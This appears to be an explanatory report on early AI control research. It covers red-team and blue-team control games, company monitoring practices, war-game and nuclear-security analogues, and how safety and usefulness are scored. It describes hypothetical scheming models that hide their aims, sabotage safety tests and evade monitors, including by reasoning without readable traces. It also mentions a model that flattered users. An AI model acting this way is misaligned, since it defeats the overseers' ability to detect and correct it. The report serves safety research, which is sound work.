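# Early AI control research: testing defences in red-team and blue-team games before developers had deployed any

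## What was there to test when AI control research began?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a developer can keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if the system is trying to cause it. The field dates from the end of 2023. In *AI Control*, Buck Shlegeris (2023) announced the field's first paper on 13 December of that year for Redwood Research, a nonprofit research group. No AI company had then publicly reported running a defence against this danger, so researchers at Redwood, and later elsewhere, built their own and tested them in simulated workplaces. Typically one team of people played the developer and another played the misbehaving AI.

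Much of this research concerns AI agents, which work towards a goal over many steps rather than answering a question and stopping, as a chatbot does. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses what to do next, often without a person approving each step. AI companies use agents themselves, for example to write code. A developer's use of its own models inside the company is usually called internal deployment.

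A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They train the model by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, such as the approval of human raters, and a model can learn to satisfy the measure without learning what the developer wanted. Many of the resulting problems are minor, such as a model flattering its users. Control research concentrates on a more serious case, still hypothetical in 2023, in which a model knows that its developer would object to its aims and hides them.

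A monitor is a person or program that reviews what an AI system does and flags suspect behaviour. It is often a second AI model, since agents can produce far more text and code than people have time to read.

### Control and alignment

Most earlier work on misaligned models belongs to alignment research, which tries to give a model the right aims. Control research treats the aims as unknown and possibly bad, and tries to limit what the model can do to pursue them. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes aligned AIs as not wanting to harm humans and controlled AIs as unable to, even if they want to. A bank uses both approaches when it tries to hire honest cashiers and also counts the tills.

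The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, had discussed confining a dangerous AI years before control research began, and recommended it only as a supplement to alignment. The newer work added a way to measure whether the confinement holds. In Redwood Research's *AI Control*, an AI counts as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is "egregiously misaligned". Researchers can check this by measuring the model's ability to get around the safeguards, without having to measure its propensity to try.

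To show that a model is aligned, a developer has to know what it would choose to do in situations that have not yet come up, and a deceptive model has every reason to behave well while people are watching. Showing that a model is controlled instead requires knowing the most damage it could do if it tried its hardest. That is also difficult to find out, but people can test it directly by making the strongest attempt they can and seeing whether the defence stops it. The answer is reliable only if the attempt is strong, but it does not depend on trusting the model's good behaviour.

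### Why researchers did not wait for dangerous models

Six weeks after the first paper, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that AI companies should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their models are misaligned and deliberately try to defeat those measures.

A developer can deal with an ordinary fault by releasing a product, watching how it behaves and repairing what goes wrong. This would not work reliably with a scheming model, which intentionally works towards gaining power while appearing cooperative. According to Redwood Research, such a model would conceal its misalignment and sabotage the experiments that the developer runs to find out whether a deployment is safe. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and a company that waited for clear proof of scheming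 before designing a defence might not get that proof until its first serious incident.

The danger could arise before a model's public release, because developers usually use a new model internally first. Internal deployment is normally the first time that a highly capable system interacts with the outside world over long tasks, and it does so among the people building its successors. A defence against sabotage has to be ready by the time employees start using the model, which leaves little time for research that begins only after the model exists.

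Greenblatt and Shlegeris also believed that companies could meet their standard without a fundamental research breakthrough. If they were right, control was largely an engineering problem, and work could begin immediately on existing models. They made this forecast while proposing the research programme themselves, when the field was only weeks old.

For some time, nothing about the models themselves suggested that control was urgent. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, judged in a risk report that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent action. It also concluded that the model could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when instructed to. But the company expected that models in the relatively near future might be capable of deliberately subverting many of its safeguards and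 alignment tests, and that this could force it to redesign many of its methods.

### What developers had in place

At the end of 2023, even companies' written safety commitments were new. These commitments, called frontier safety policies, set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The first company piloted such a policy in September 2023, three months before the first control paper, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own.

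The *AI Safety Index* (2025) compares in detail what AI companies were doing in the middle of 2025, a year and a half after AI control research began. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The Institute's staff collect evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts grades it. For the summer 2025 edition, staff gathered evidence between 24 March and 24 June on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

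In part of its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute assessed seven companies on internal monitoring and control, looking separately at the plans they had stated and the safeguards they had implemented. The entry for implemented safeguards is "None found" for all seven. Google DeepMind had stated an "early sketch of a plan without technical details", and the researchers could find no control plan from the other six.

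These entries describe 2025, so the conclusion about 2023 is an inference, though it seems a safe one. If a company had publicly described a working defence against its own models in December 2023, a search in 2025 should have found it, unless the company had since abandoned the defence and everyone had forgotten it.

The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025), added Alibaba Cloud, for a total of eight companies, and covered evidence up to 8 November. There was still no company with a full public control plan, and the institute again credited Google DeepMind with an early sketch. The only new item was a set of emergency measures reported by Zhipu AI, by then trading as Z.ai. The company said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours and quickly restrict particular abilities such as web browsing. It also reported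 holding at least one live drill in the previous year and having a written response plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

Measures like these are useful once somebody has noticed that something is wrong, but they do not detect the problem, which is the first difficulty with a model that hides its behaviour. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could also roll back models quickly, and had done so after an update made one of them overly flattering, a fault that was plainly visible.

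The winter questionnaire also included a question about which safeguards each company required before giving many of its own teams access to a new model. The options included analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity and live monitoring of suspicious outputs. No company selected either in the answers that the Future of Life Institute published. One company reported keeping logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, and one said that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.

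### What the safety frameworks promised

Three companies had nonetheless written something about monitoring into their safety policies by 2025, and the promises differ in how specific they are.

Google DeepMind came closest to describing a defence. It proposed running an automated monitor over the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they act, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes from version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The company would use the monitor once a model could plan well enough to undermine human control if nobody added protections. It considered this effective for models at that level, but only while their important reasoning stayed visible. For models that could reason effectively without leaving a readable trace, the company wrote only that further measures "may be warranted" and that researchers were actively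 working on them.

The previous version of the same framework, 2.0, went further in one respect. It called on developers to run control evaluations and use the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Future of Life Institute traces the term "control evaluations" to the 2023 control paper. The safety case had to show that the risk from a deceptive model was low enough for deployment "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". This wording is very close to Redwood's definition, and it appeared in a major developer's policy less than two years after the first paper.

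Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reached the "High" level in cybersecurity would need strong safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deployed it widely inside the company. An appendix lists measures that might qualify, including a monitoring AI that supervises an agent's actions, a system that requires a human to approve them, a faithful record of the model's reasoning that people can read, and a log that nobody can edit, kept for later review. These were examples, and the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI did not specify which it would use.

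Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to writing an "affirmative case" once AI could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The case would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Monitoring was one possible means, but the policy left the choice of defence open. One of the expert reviewers for the winter index thought the threshold unrealistically high because people are "not good enough at eliciting and making effective use of AI capabilities". A company that underestimates what its model can do will also be late in recognising that the model has reached the threshold.

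All of these commitments depended on models reaching some future level of capability, so a company could meet them in 2025 without running a monitor. They were also unusual. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, and its summary of the threats they cover lists misalignment by name only for Google DeepMind. It lists loss of control, a closely related concern, for Naver and xAI. Most of the other policies deal mainly with people misusing a model, for instance to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, which requires rather different protections.

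The frameworks gave researchers very little to test beyond a general idea of a defence. They did not describe a working monitor in enough detail for an outsider to estimate how much of a model's activity it would cover, what share of attacks it would catch, or how often it would flag harmless work.

### How far to trust "None found"

The Future of Life Institute's index records what its researchers could find, which may be less than what companies were doing. They relied mainly on public evidence. The Institute also sent each company a questionnaire, but only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI returned it in the summer round, so the entries for Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta are based only on published material. Five of the eight companies replied in the winter round. The Institute acknowledged in that edition that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell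 poor transparency from poor practice.

The standard was also demanding. In the winter edition, general statements about monitoring did not count unless they came with technical details, capability thresholds or a timetable. Research on monitoring counted only if the company said something about putting it into use, so a developer could be studying control seriously and still receive an empty entry.

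At least one entry was incomplete. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 28 October 2025), the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4, revealed that Anthropic had some automatic monitoring of its employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in the summer when the index recorded none. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the news that the company had "any monitoring" of this kind and said every developer should copy it. The report came out eleven days before the winter edition's cut-off date, but Anthropic's entry there still does not mention it.

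No developer had publicly described monitoring its own models as a defence when the field began, though it would be wrong to claim that none was doing so in the middle of 2025. The lack of public descriptions mattered because outside researchers could not study a system they did not know about. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed a public monitoring and control plan for OpenAI, but it still found none for five of the nine companies it covered.

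### Inventing the test

In December 2023, control researchers knew of no monitor in use against misaligned models, so they had to design the defence themselves. They also had no record of past performance to study. Normally, researchers can use such a record to judge whether a safeguard works, for example by counting the break-ins that burglar alarms caught and missed.

Researchers also had no known attacker to test. No developer had reported catching a model in a serious attempt to sabotage its work, and a model that was good at hiding would not have revealed itself. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* says that researchers in the first study used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as a stand-in for a potentially deceptive one. Records of what agents did inside AI companies were private, so researchers also had to invent the workplace, including its tasks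 and opportunities for harm.

People had to play each side seriously, because a defence looks better than it is when the attack on it is half-hearted. The researchers borrowed an arrangement from military exercises and computer security. A blue team stands in for the developer and chooses the defence, and a red team stands in for the misaligned model and tries to defeat it.

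## Where did the red-team and blue-team method come from?

The names "red team" and "blue team" date from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulated conflicts for the US military in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Officials soon used such teams for other questions. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, set up one of each to explore which company should win a contract for an experimental aircraft.

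Planners tend to imagine an opponent who behaves as they expect. Members of a red team have a reason to look for what the planners overlooked, because they succeed by finding it.

Computer security specialists later adopted the method. A company asks a red team to break into its network and explain how it got in. A blue team, usually the employees responsible for security, tries to detect and stop the intruders. The defenders often get no warning of a full red-team exercise, so that they treat it as a real intrusion. In a penetration test, a more limited exercise, they know that the attack is coming. A third group, sometimes called the white team, sets the rules, such as which systems the attackers must leave alone.

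Rules like these are necessary because no organisation can let its own red team do serious damage. But the rules also influence who wins, as a military and a civilian example from the United States show.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million war game that U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002, on the orders of Congress. More than 13,500 people took part, some at computers and some in live manoeuvres. The command wanted to assess rapid decisive operations, a concept that was supposed to let US forces finish a campaign in weeks instead of months. The concept relied heavily on operational net assessment, a new intelligence process meant to help commanders predict how an enemy would respond.

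The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played a rogue general commanding the red forces. Before the game began, General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, described it as "free play" and told reporters that Van Riper had the opportunity to win.

Van Riper gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report he submitted at the end of the game. A researcher at the National Security Archive (2024), a group that works to open government records, asked for the report, and the Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years later, in 2024.

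He knew that US forces could intercept electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers direct aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. When the blue side issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, he took the deadline to be the planned start of the war. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he intended to use, and the blue side did not react. He then decided to strike first. Missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences, and the US lost nineteen ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes, according to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

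The controllers paused the game and brought most of the fleet back. They ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, they reached this number by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

They also restricted what the red side could do. Red forces were already barred from starting significant attacks at night, because the blue side lacked the staff to play around the clock. The controllers rewrote the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. Under the last version, blue ground forces could start a fight but red ground forces could not. Also on 29 July, the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to the officer playing his chief of staff.

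From then on the controllers scripted more and more of the game, often working backwards from the result they needed. They planned to switch off a red air-defence unit near the route of an airborne landing. When the blue side could not gather enough troops to attack four disputed islands, they told the red side to surrender two of them. Blue intelligence could not find the red commander in the simulation, so the controllers supplied his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. They also refused the red side's requests to use chemical weapons, which Van Riper considered his most important means of fighting a stronger opponent.

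Van Riper concluded that after 29 July the blue commander no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who "could win". He doubted that anyone could use a scripted event to assess the concepts. He told Jones that he had stepped down as red commander but stayed on as an adviser.

### What the organisers said

The organisers denied fixing the outcome. At a news conference recorded in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), General Peter Pace said he "absolutely" believed that the game was not rigged. He explained that exercises routinely bring destroyed units back because a soldier who "dies" on the first day would otherwise spend the next thirteen in the desert doing nothing.

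Kernan gave a longer defence a month later, in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so he could not keep real troops waiting while imaginary chemicals cleared from a landing zone. He said Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise between two forces, when it was an experiment that had to test a long list of ideas in a fixed time. Kernan also said he wished he had never used the words "free play".

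He also objected to the sinking of the fleet on technical grounds. The real ships in the game had to stay in approved training lanes close to the shore, and the software had moved the simulated ships to match them. The Navy would normally have kept its ships over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they were firing at civilian traffic. Faults in the simulation therefore contributed to the red side's victory.

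It is hard to say how much these faults contributed to the fleet's losses. Van Riper's report describes a related fault, which prevented blue missiles from shooting down any missile launched from the air. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage later removed every hit from an air-launched missile and found that the fleet would have lost only one fewer ship. But that correction did not account for the ships' positions or the defences that the controllers had turned off.

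The attack also exposed a failure in the blue team's new intelligence process, operational net assessment. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's concept development, could see both sides' plans and knew that the strike was coming. The blue commander sensed it too, but his staff, who were using the new process, had no idea. Kernan judged afterwards that operational net assessment was not ready for use, and he held back a second major concept as well.

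Restarting the game was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting to train. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, told Jones that an organisation running such a complex event would refloat the fleet if it had to. The later blue victories are much weaker evidence, because the controllers had told the red forces where to stand and when to give up. Gary Anderson, who had been on the red team, and Dilegge wrote in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that wargaming teachers had used the game for over a decade as an example of how not to run one.

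### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants in the United States and oversees their security. From 1991 to 2001 it tested plants with mock terrorist attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. The attackers tried to reach and sabotage vital equipment while the plant's guards tried to stop them. The NRC based the attacks on what it calls the design basis threat, a written description of the enemy that plants had to be able to defeat, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics.

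After the attacks of 11 September 2001, members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to review the programme. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined the reports of 80 exercises and found problems with both the defence and the attack.

The NRC gave plants up to twelve months' notice so that they could arrange a second team of guards to protect the site during the exercise. In at least 45 of the 80 exercises, the plant used the time to strengthen the defence being tested, by giving its guards more training, bringing in more of them, or adding barriers or defensive positions. An NRC official told the auditors that this was an undercount. By his figures, plants used more guards than their security plans required in 52 of the first 55 exercises, exceeding the plans by 80 percent on average. Plants could return to their usual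 security afterwards, and the NRC had no power to object because the extra measures had never been part of the plan.

The preparation seems to have made a large difference:

| Defence used in the exercise | Plants | Plants that failed to stop the attackers at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the security plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As set out in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Plants chose whether to prepare, so some of this difference may reflect better management rather than extra guards. But if the official's count is right, at least seven of the 35 plants in the second row also had extra guards, which would usually make the difference look smaller than it was. The second row would have given a regulator a better idea of how safe the plants were on an ordinary day.

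The attackers were also weaker than the terrorists they represented. Plants recruited them from off-duty guards, guards from other companies' plants, and managers. The guards had trained only to defend a plant, and the managers had little training of any kind. Some attackers had an interest in losing, because their defeat would show that their employer's security was adequate.

Both sides generally carried rubber guns, so judges had to decide who had shot whom. In one exercise, the judges could not tell when anyone had fired. A few exercises instead used laser equipment, which registers hits automatically.

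None of the exercises included every capability in the design basis threat. The official who had run the programme told GAO that with the full set, the attackers would have succeeded too often and the programme might have been abolished. Plants took part voluntarily, and a red team that depends on the goodwill of the people it tests is under some pressure to go easy on them.

The auditors compared the NRC's exercises with those of the Department of Energy, which protects its own nuclear sites. The department also gave sites notice of exercises and let them prepare, but it required them to keep any improvements permanently and sent inspectors back to check. Its attackers came from a dedicated force trained in offensive tactics. It tested each site every year, while the NRC visited each plant about once every eight years.

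### What the regulator changed

The NRC had corrected one fault before the audit. In November 2000 it stopped plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise. It ran only eight more exercises before suspending the programme in September 2001.

In 2003 the NRC began a series of trial exercises and planned to test each plant every three years. It also studied the use of laser equipment and reviewed how the Department of Energy trained its mock attackers. In April 2003 it issued a tougher design basis threat. In a letter about GAO's draft audit, the NRC (2003) complained that the report did not give a balanced or very useful picture of its work. GAO replied that it could assess only the old programme because the NRC had not yet established a permanent replacement.

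By the time GAO published *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC had restarted regular exercises and tested 20 of the 65 sites. The auditors found that the programme had improved, and the NRC reported that sites were generally performing well. But information about the scenario for one mock attack had not been kept secure, which may have helped the plant's guards perform better.

The auditors also found that the NRC's threat specialists had dropped certain weapons from their draft of the new description of the enemy after the nuclear industry objected to them. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence, not from the objections. The commissioners then decided that private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against two more weapons, and left them out, although the specialists thought terrorists could plausibly use them. That may have been a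 sensible way to divide responsibility between companies and the government, but a plant that passed its test had shown only that it could defeat attackers who matched the NRC's description.

### What the attacker should know

Control researchers themselves compared their method to security tests at nuclear plants. The ideal way to test a defence against a misaligned model would be to attack it inside a real AI company, but that would be dangerous and expensive, and nobody has a perfect way to recognise a catastrophe as it happens. Nuclear inspectors cannot sabotage a working reactor either, so their red teams carry out modified parts of an attack, using as much of the real plant as they safely can. The researchers proposed testing AI defences in a similar way.

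Researchers also had to decide how much the red team should know. Computer security has an answer that goes back to the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. He argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle is partly practical. Many people have to know how a system works to build and run it, so the design is likely to leak eventually, and a design is much harder to replace than a key. The blue side in Millennium Challenge had a weakness of this kind. Its ability to listen to radio and telephone traffic was common knowledge, and that ability became much less useful once the red commander sent his orders by courier.

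The principle is at least as relevant to AI. A model learns from enormous amounts of public text, which may include papers about the defences its developer uses. A model that writes code inside the company might also come across the monitoring software. A developer would be unwise to rely on its model's ignorance, so a test should give the red team at least as much knowledge as the model could plausibly acquire.

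Generous assumptions about what the attacker knows also make a successful defence more informative. If a defence stops a red team that understands it well, it should also stop an equally skilled attacker who knows less. A failure is harder to interpret, since a real model might not have known enough to carry out the same attack. In a safety test, overestimating the attacker is usually better than underestimating it, because it leads a developer to add protection it may not need rather than trust protection that does not work.

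This advantage comes only from what the red team knows. The guards who may have learned the attack scenario in advance made their plant look safer than it was. In a control game, a blue team that knew which attack was coming could likewise build a defence that stopped that attack and little else.

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes a similar balance in practice. The red team gets a great deal of information and help while it prepares its attack, but it does not see the specific cases used in the game, which play roughly the part of Kerckhoffs's key. The essay also warns against unlimited caution, because a developer that assumed the worst about everything could not plan at all. A red team with unlimited knowledge and ability would defeat every defence, so the results would not help anyone choose between defences.

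### Exercises with nothing real to defend

Despite their faults, the nuclear exercises tested defences that were already in use. The guns were rubber, but the fences, alarms and guards belonged to a working plant. If the attackers found a gap in the fence, the owner could repair it, and the next exercise could check the repair. A company that hires a red team to break into its network gets the same benefit.

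Millennium Challenge mixed real and simulated forces, and much of the dispute about it concerned the simulated ones. In the software, the blue side fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the United States could have had by 2007, even if the first batch arrived a year early. This made the defence look too strong, while the ships' position and disabled weapons made it look too weak. People could identify these errors because they could compare the simulation with a real navy. Navy officers complained to Kernan that they never fought that way, and Van Riper could check the interceptor count against the production schedule.

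The early control games simulated the defence as well as the attack. A blue-team win could show that a design was promising, but a developer would still have to build it and find out whether it worked with real employees and real tasks. The Navy had checked Kernan's simulated fleet against a real one, but nobody outside the AI companies could do the same for the simulated monitor.

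## What did a control game measure?

In a control game, the blue team first chooses a defence, which it has to keep for the whole round. The red team then studies the defence, plans an attack and directs an AI model to carry it out, so that the model plays the part of a misaligned one. The researchers run the attack on many simulated tasks and score the defence on safety, which is how often no harm gets through, and usefulness, which is how much good work survives. They measure usefulness with a model that is only trying to do the tasks. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this arrangement in *AI Control* (December 2023). The survey of earlier work in *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes that paper as the beginning of the field.

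Physical security researchers use the same order of moves in security games, which are mathematical models of problems such as scheduling guard patrols or catching poachers. The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it and responds. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains that moving second favours the attacker. The attacker still does not learn everything about the defence. Someone who watches a building for a month can work out how often the guards pass a door without knowing whether they will be there at three o'clock on a particular night.

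Having the attacker move second does not suit every problem. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) restricts this order to attackers who can watch the defender, and notes that researchers usually model malware and network defences as moving at the same time. Control researchers let the red team move second because a developer should not rely on its model being ignorant of the defences, which is the same reasoning that underlies Kerckhoffs's principle.

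*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists three other advantages that the red team has over a real misaligned model: it has private knowledge of the countermeasures, can revise its attacks more easily, and can use AI assistance. A red team can try another plan the day after its first one fails, while a model that fails inside a real company may have revealed that it is misaligned.

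### Assuming the worst about the model's intentions

By design, the red team tells the model to attack, so the game's scores don't measure whether the model would have attacked on its own.

A control game measures only a model's capabilities, which researchers who test AI models distinguish from its propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, while its propensities are its tendencies to behave in certain ways. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can tell someone how to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

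Clymer and colleagues show where the result of a control game fits in a safety case. A developer can argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, that it could not do so under the restrictions in force, or that it would not do so even if it could. Control games support the second argument, in which the developer assumes that some of its models are pursuing their "best available strategy" for causing a catastrophe and tries to show that the strategy would fail.

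In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and put control evaluations under opportunity. They call the rate at which models get past the controls a "direct measure of how much real opportunity remains".

A little arithmetic shows what the assumption does. Let p be the chance that a model attempts something harmful when it has an opening, and let S be the chance that the defence holds. The chance of harm at each opening is then

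p × (1 − S)

A control game estimates S. Nobody had a reliable way to estimate p for a model that might be hiding its aims, so control researchers in effect set it to 1, as if the model attacked at every opening. If S is 0.92, harm then follows from 8 openings in 100. If the model would attack at only one opening in a thousand, the figure falls to 8 in 100,000. Since p cannot be greater than 1, the first figure is an upper limit on the risk, provided the estimate of S is right.

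Some researchers object to treating a model's intentions as a side issue. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, accepts that a model capable of harm poses a risk even if it has no tendency to cause any. But it describes that risk as "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. If a company's model is compliant, losing a control game is a much smaller problem than it would seem from the score alone.

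The objection is correct about the size of the risk, but a developer can act on that objection only if it knows that its model is compliant, and a deceptive model would look compliant in tests. The developer cannot infer a model's intentions from its abilities either. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models under pressure would do if they had dangerous tools, and found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to behave safely.

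A full estimate of risk needs measures of both a model's capabilities and its propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both to judge how likely harm is, and describes the science of measuring either as at an early stage. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to become the most important kind in the long run, because a sufficiently capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity to do harm whatever its developer does.

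Specialists still separate whether monitors would catch a rogue model from how likely a model is to scheme. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, published in November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed a list of claims about monitoring that independent evaluators could check inside AI companies. One claim is that the monitors would detect a model that went rogue during internal deployment. monika_j and Hobbhahn discuss the likelihood of scheming in a separate post.

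### The minimum over attacks

A defence may stop one attack almost every time and another much less often. Let S(D, a) be the chance that defence D holds against attack a. A capable attacker would choose the attack that works best, so the true safety of a defence is its lowest score against any attack that is possible:

true safety of D = minimum of S(D, a) over all possible attacks

A red team has limited time and imagination, so the researchers can report only

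reported safety of D = minimum of S(D, a) over the attacks tried

The reported figure is the lowest score among the attacks the red team tried, while the true figure is the lowest among all possible attacks. Because the possible attacks include every one the red team tried, the reported figure must be equal to or higher than the true one, apart from sampling error from running each attack a limited number of times.

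Suppose a red team tries three attacks on a defence, which holds with probability 0.99 against the first, 0.97 against the second and 0.92 against the third. The researchers report a safety of 0.92. If the defence would hold with probability only 0.70 against a fourth attack that nobody thought of, the true safety is 0.70. The best attack would succeed 30 times in 100, almost four times as often as the reported figure implies.

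The three scores average 0.96, but that would be the wrong number to report, because an attacker does not choose at random. Neighbouring fields have had the same problem with averages. One is adversarial robustness, which studies how well AI systems such as image classifiers withstand inputs altered to fool them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a classifier that gets 90 percent of altered images right may still have some images that are very easy to attack, which the average does not reveal. It also notes that early studies of whether attackers could tell whose records were in a model's training data underestimated the risk because they used average success rates. Later studies concentrated on the unusual records that were easiest to identify.

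Trying more attacks brings the reported figure closer to the true worst case, but usually nobody can tell how close. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) criticises existing collections of attacks on image classifiers for leaving an unknown gap between the measured result and the worst case. It proposes a larger pool of attacks and a method for choosing among them, which gives a closer estimate when more computing is used. Even then, the estimate approaches only the worst result the pool can produce, and a stronger attack may exist outside it.

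A defence's measured safety can be much higher than its safety against an attacker who picks the right attack for each task, even when the red team has tried every basic type of attack. For example, there might be 100 tasks and 100 attacks, with each attack succeeding on a different task and failing on the other 99. The defence would score 0.99 against every attack, so its minimum score would also be 0.99. But an attacker who knew which attack worked on which task would succeed every time, so the defence's safety against that attacker would be zero.

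Goodfellow (2018) described this problem for image classifiers in *New CleverHans Feature*. He showed that reporting only the most successful attack can understate the worst-case error rate by an amount that approaches 100 percent as the number of attacks grows. He recommended finding the most damaging attack for each image and then averaging the results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes the same advice in its checklist for evaluators.

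This method could be too pessimistic for a control game. Someone attacking an image classifier can often try many alterations and keep the one that works, but a model inside a company may get only one attempt at a task and have no way of knowing which attack will succeed. The true figure for the 100 tasks would then be between 0.99 and zero, depending on how well the model could match attacks to tasks. In the formula, any rule for matching them counts as another attack, and a red team that tested the 100 attacks only separately would not have tried it.

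### Why safety needs a second score

Safety alone is a poor measure of a defence, because a developer can achieve perfect safety by not using the model. Suppose the defence in the earlier example leaves 90 percent of the model's good work intact. A second, stricter defence lets the red team's best attack through only once in 100 attempts, but it also stops more than half of the good work.

| Choice | Reported safety | Usefulness |
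|---|---|---|
| Use the model with no defence | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| First defence | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Second defence | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Do not use the model | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is the safest and the first is the most useful. Neither of the two defences is better on both measures. A company might accept the second defence where a single successful attack could be disastrous, and the first where it could repair the damage. One reasonable rule is to decide how much usefulness the company needs, then choose the defence with the highest minimum safety among those that provide it.

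The two scores also show whether a defence is worth building. A company could reduce its risk without one by giving the unprotected model fewer tasks, so a defence is worthwhile only if it is safer than this at the same usefulness. In this example, an attack on the unprotected model succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the company used that model for nine tasks in ten, usefulness would be 0.90 and harm would get through on 72 percent of all tasks, for a safety of 0.28. The first defence has a safety of 0.92 at the same usefulness. At a usefulness of 0.45, giving the unprotected model less work would result in a safety of 0.64, compared with 0.99 under the second defence.

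In *AI Control*, Greenblatt and colleagues found that some defences combined safety and usefulness better than simple alternatives. Such a comparison is easier to establish than the absolute safety of any one defence, but unknown attacks can still make it wrong. The first defence in the table has a true safety of 0.70 once the untried attack is included. If an undiscovered weakness lowered the second defence's true safety to 0.60, that defence would be both less safe and less useful than the first, even though its reported safety score was clearly higher. A fair comparison therefore requires the red team to work equally hard against each defence.

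Similar trade-offs occur elsewhere in AI safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that limiting what a model learns can make it less commercially valuable, since the coding skills customers want are also useful for cyberattacks. For monitors in real use, Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report both the share of known bad behaviour the monitor flags and how often it raises a false alarm. Both measures are needed because a monitor that flagged everything would score perfectly on the first but be useless.

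### How much safety would be enough

After a defeat, a blue team can repair its defence and let the red team study the new version, starting another round. Asa Cooper Stickland, a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reported in the talk *AI Control Needs Redteaming* that defences improved greatly over three rounds but were still far less reliable than they needed to be.

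The reliability a defence needs depends on how many chances an attacker gets. A defence that stops 92 percent of attempts has about a 57 percent chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts. Failures also add up in a different kind of attack, in which outsiders write inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that, in tests, these attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each had only about a 7 percent chance of success.

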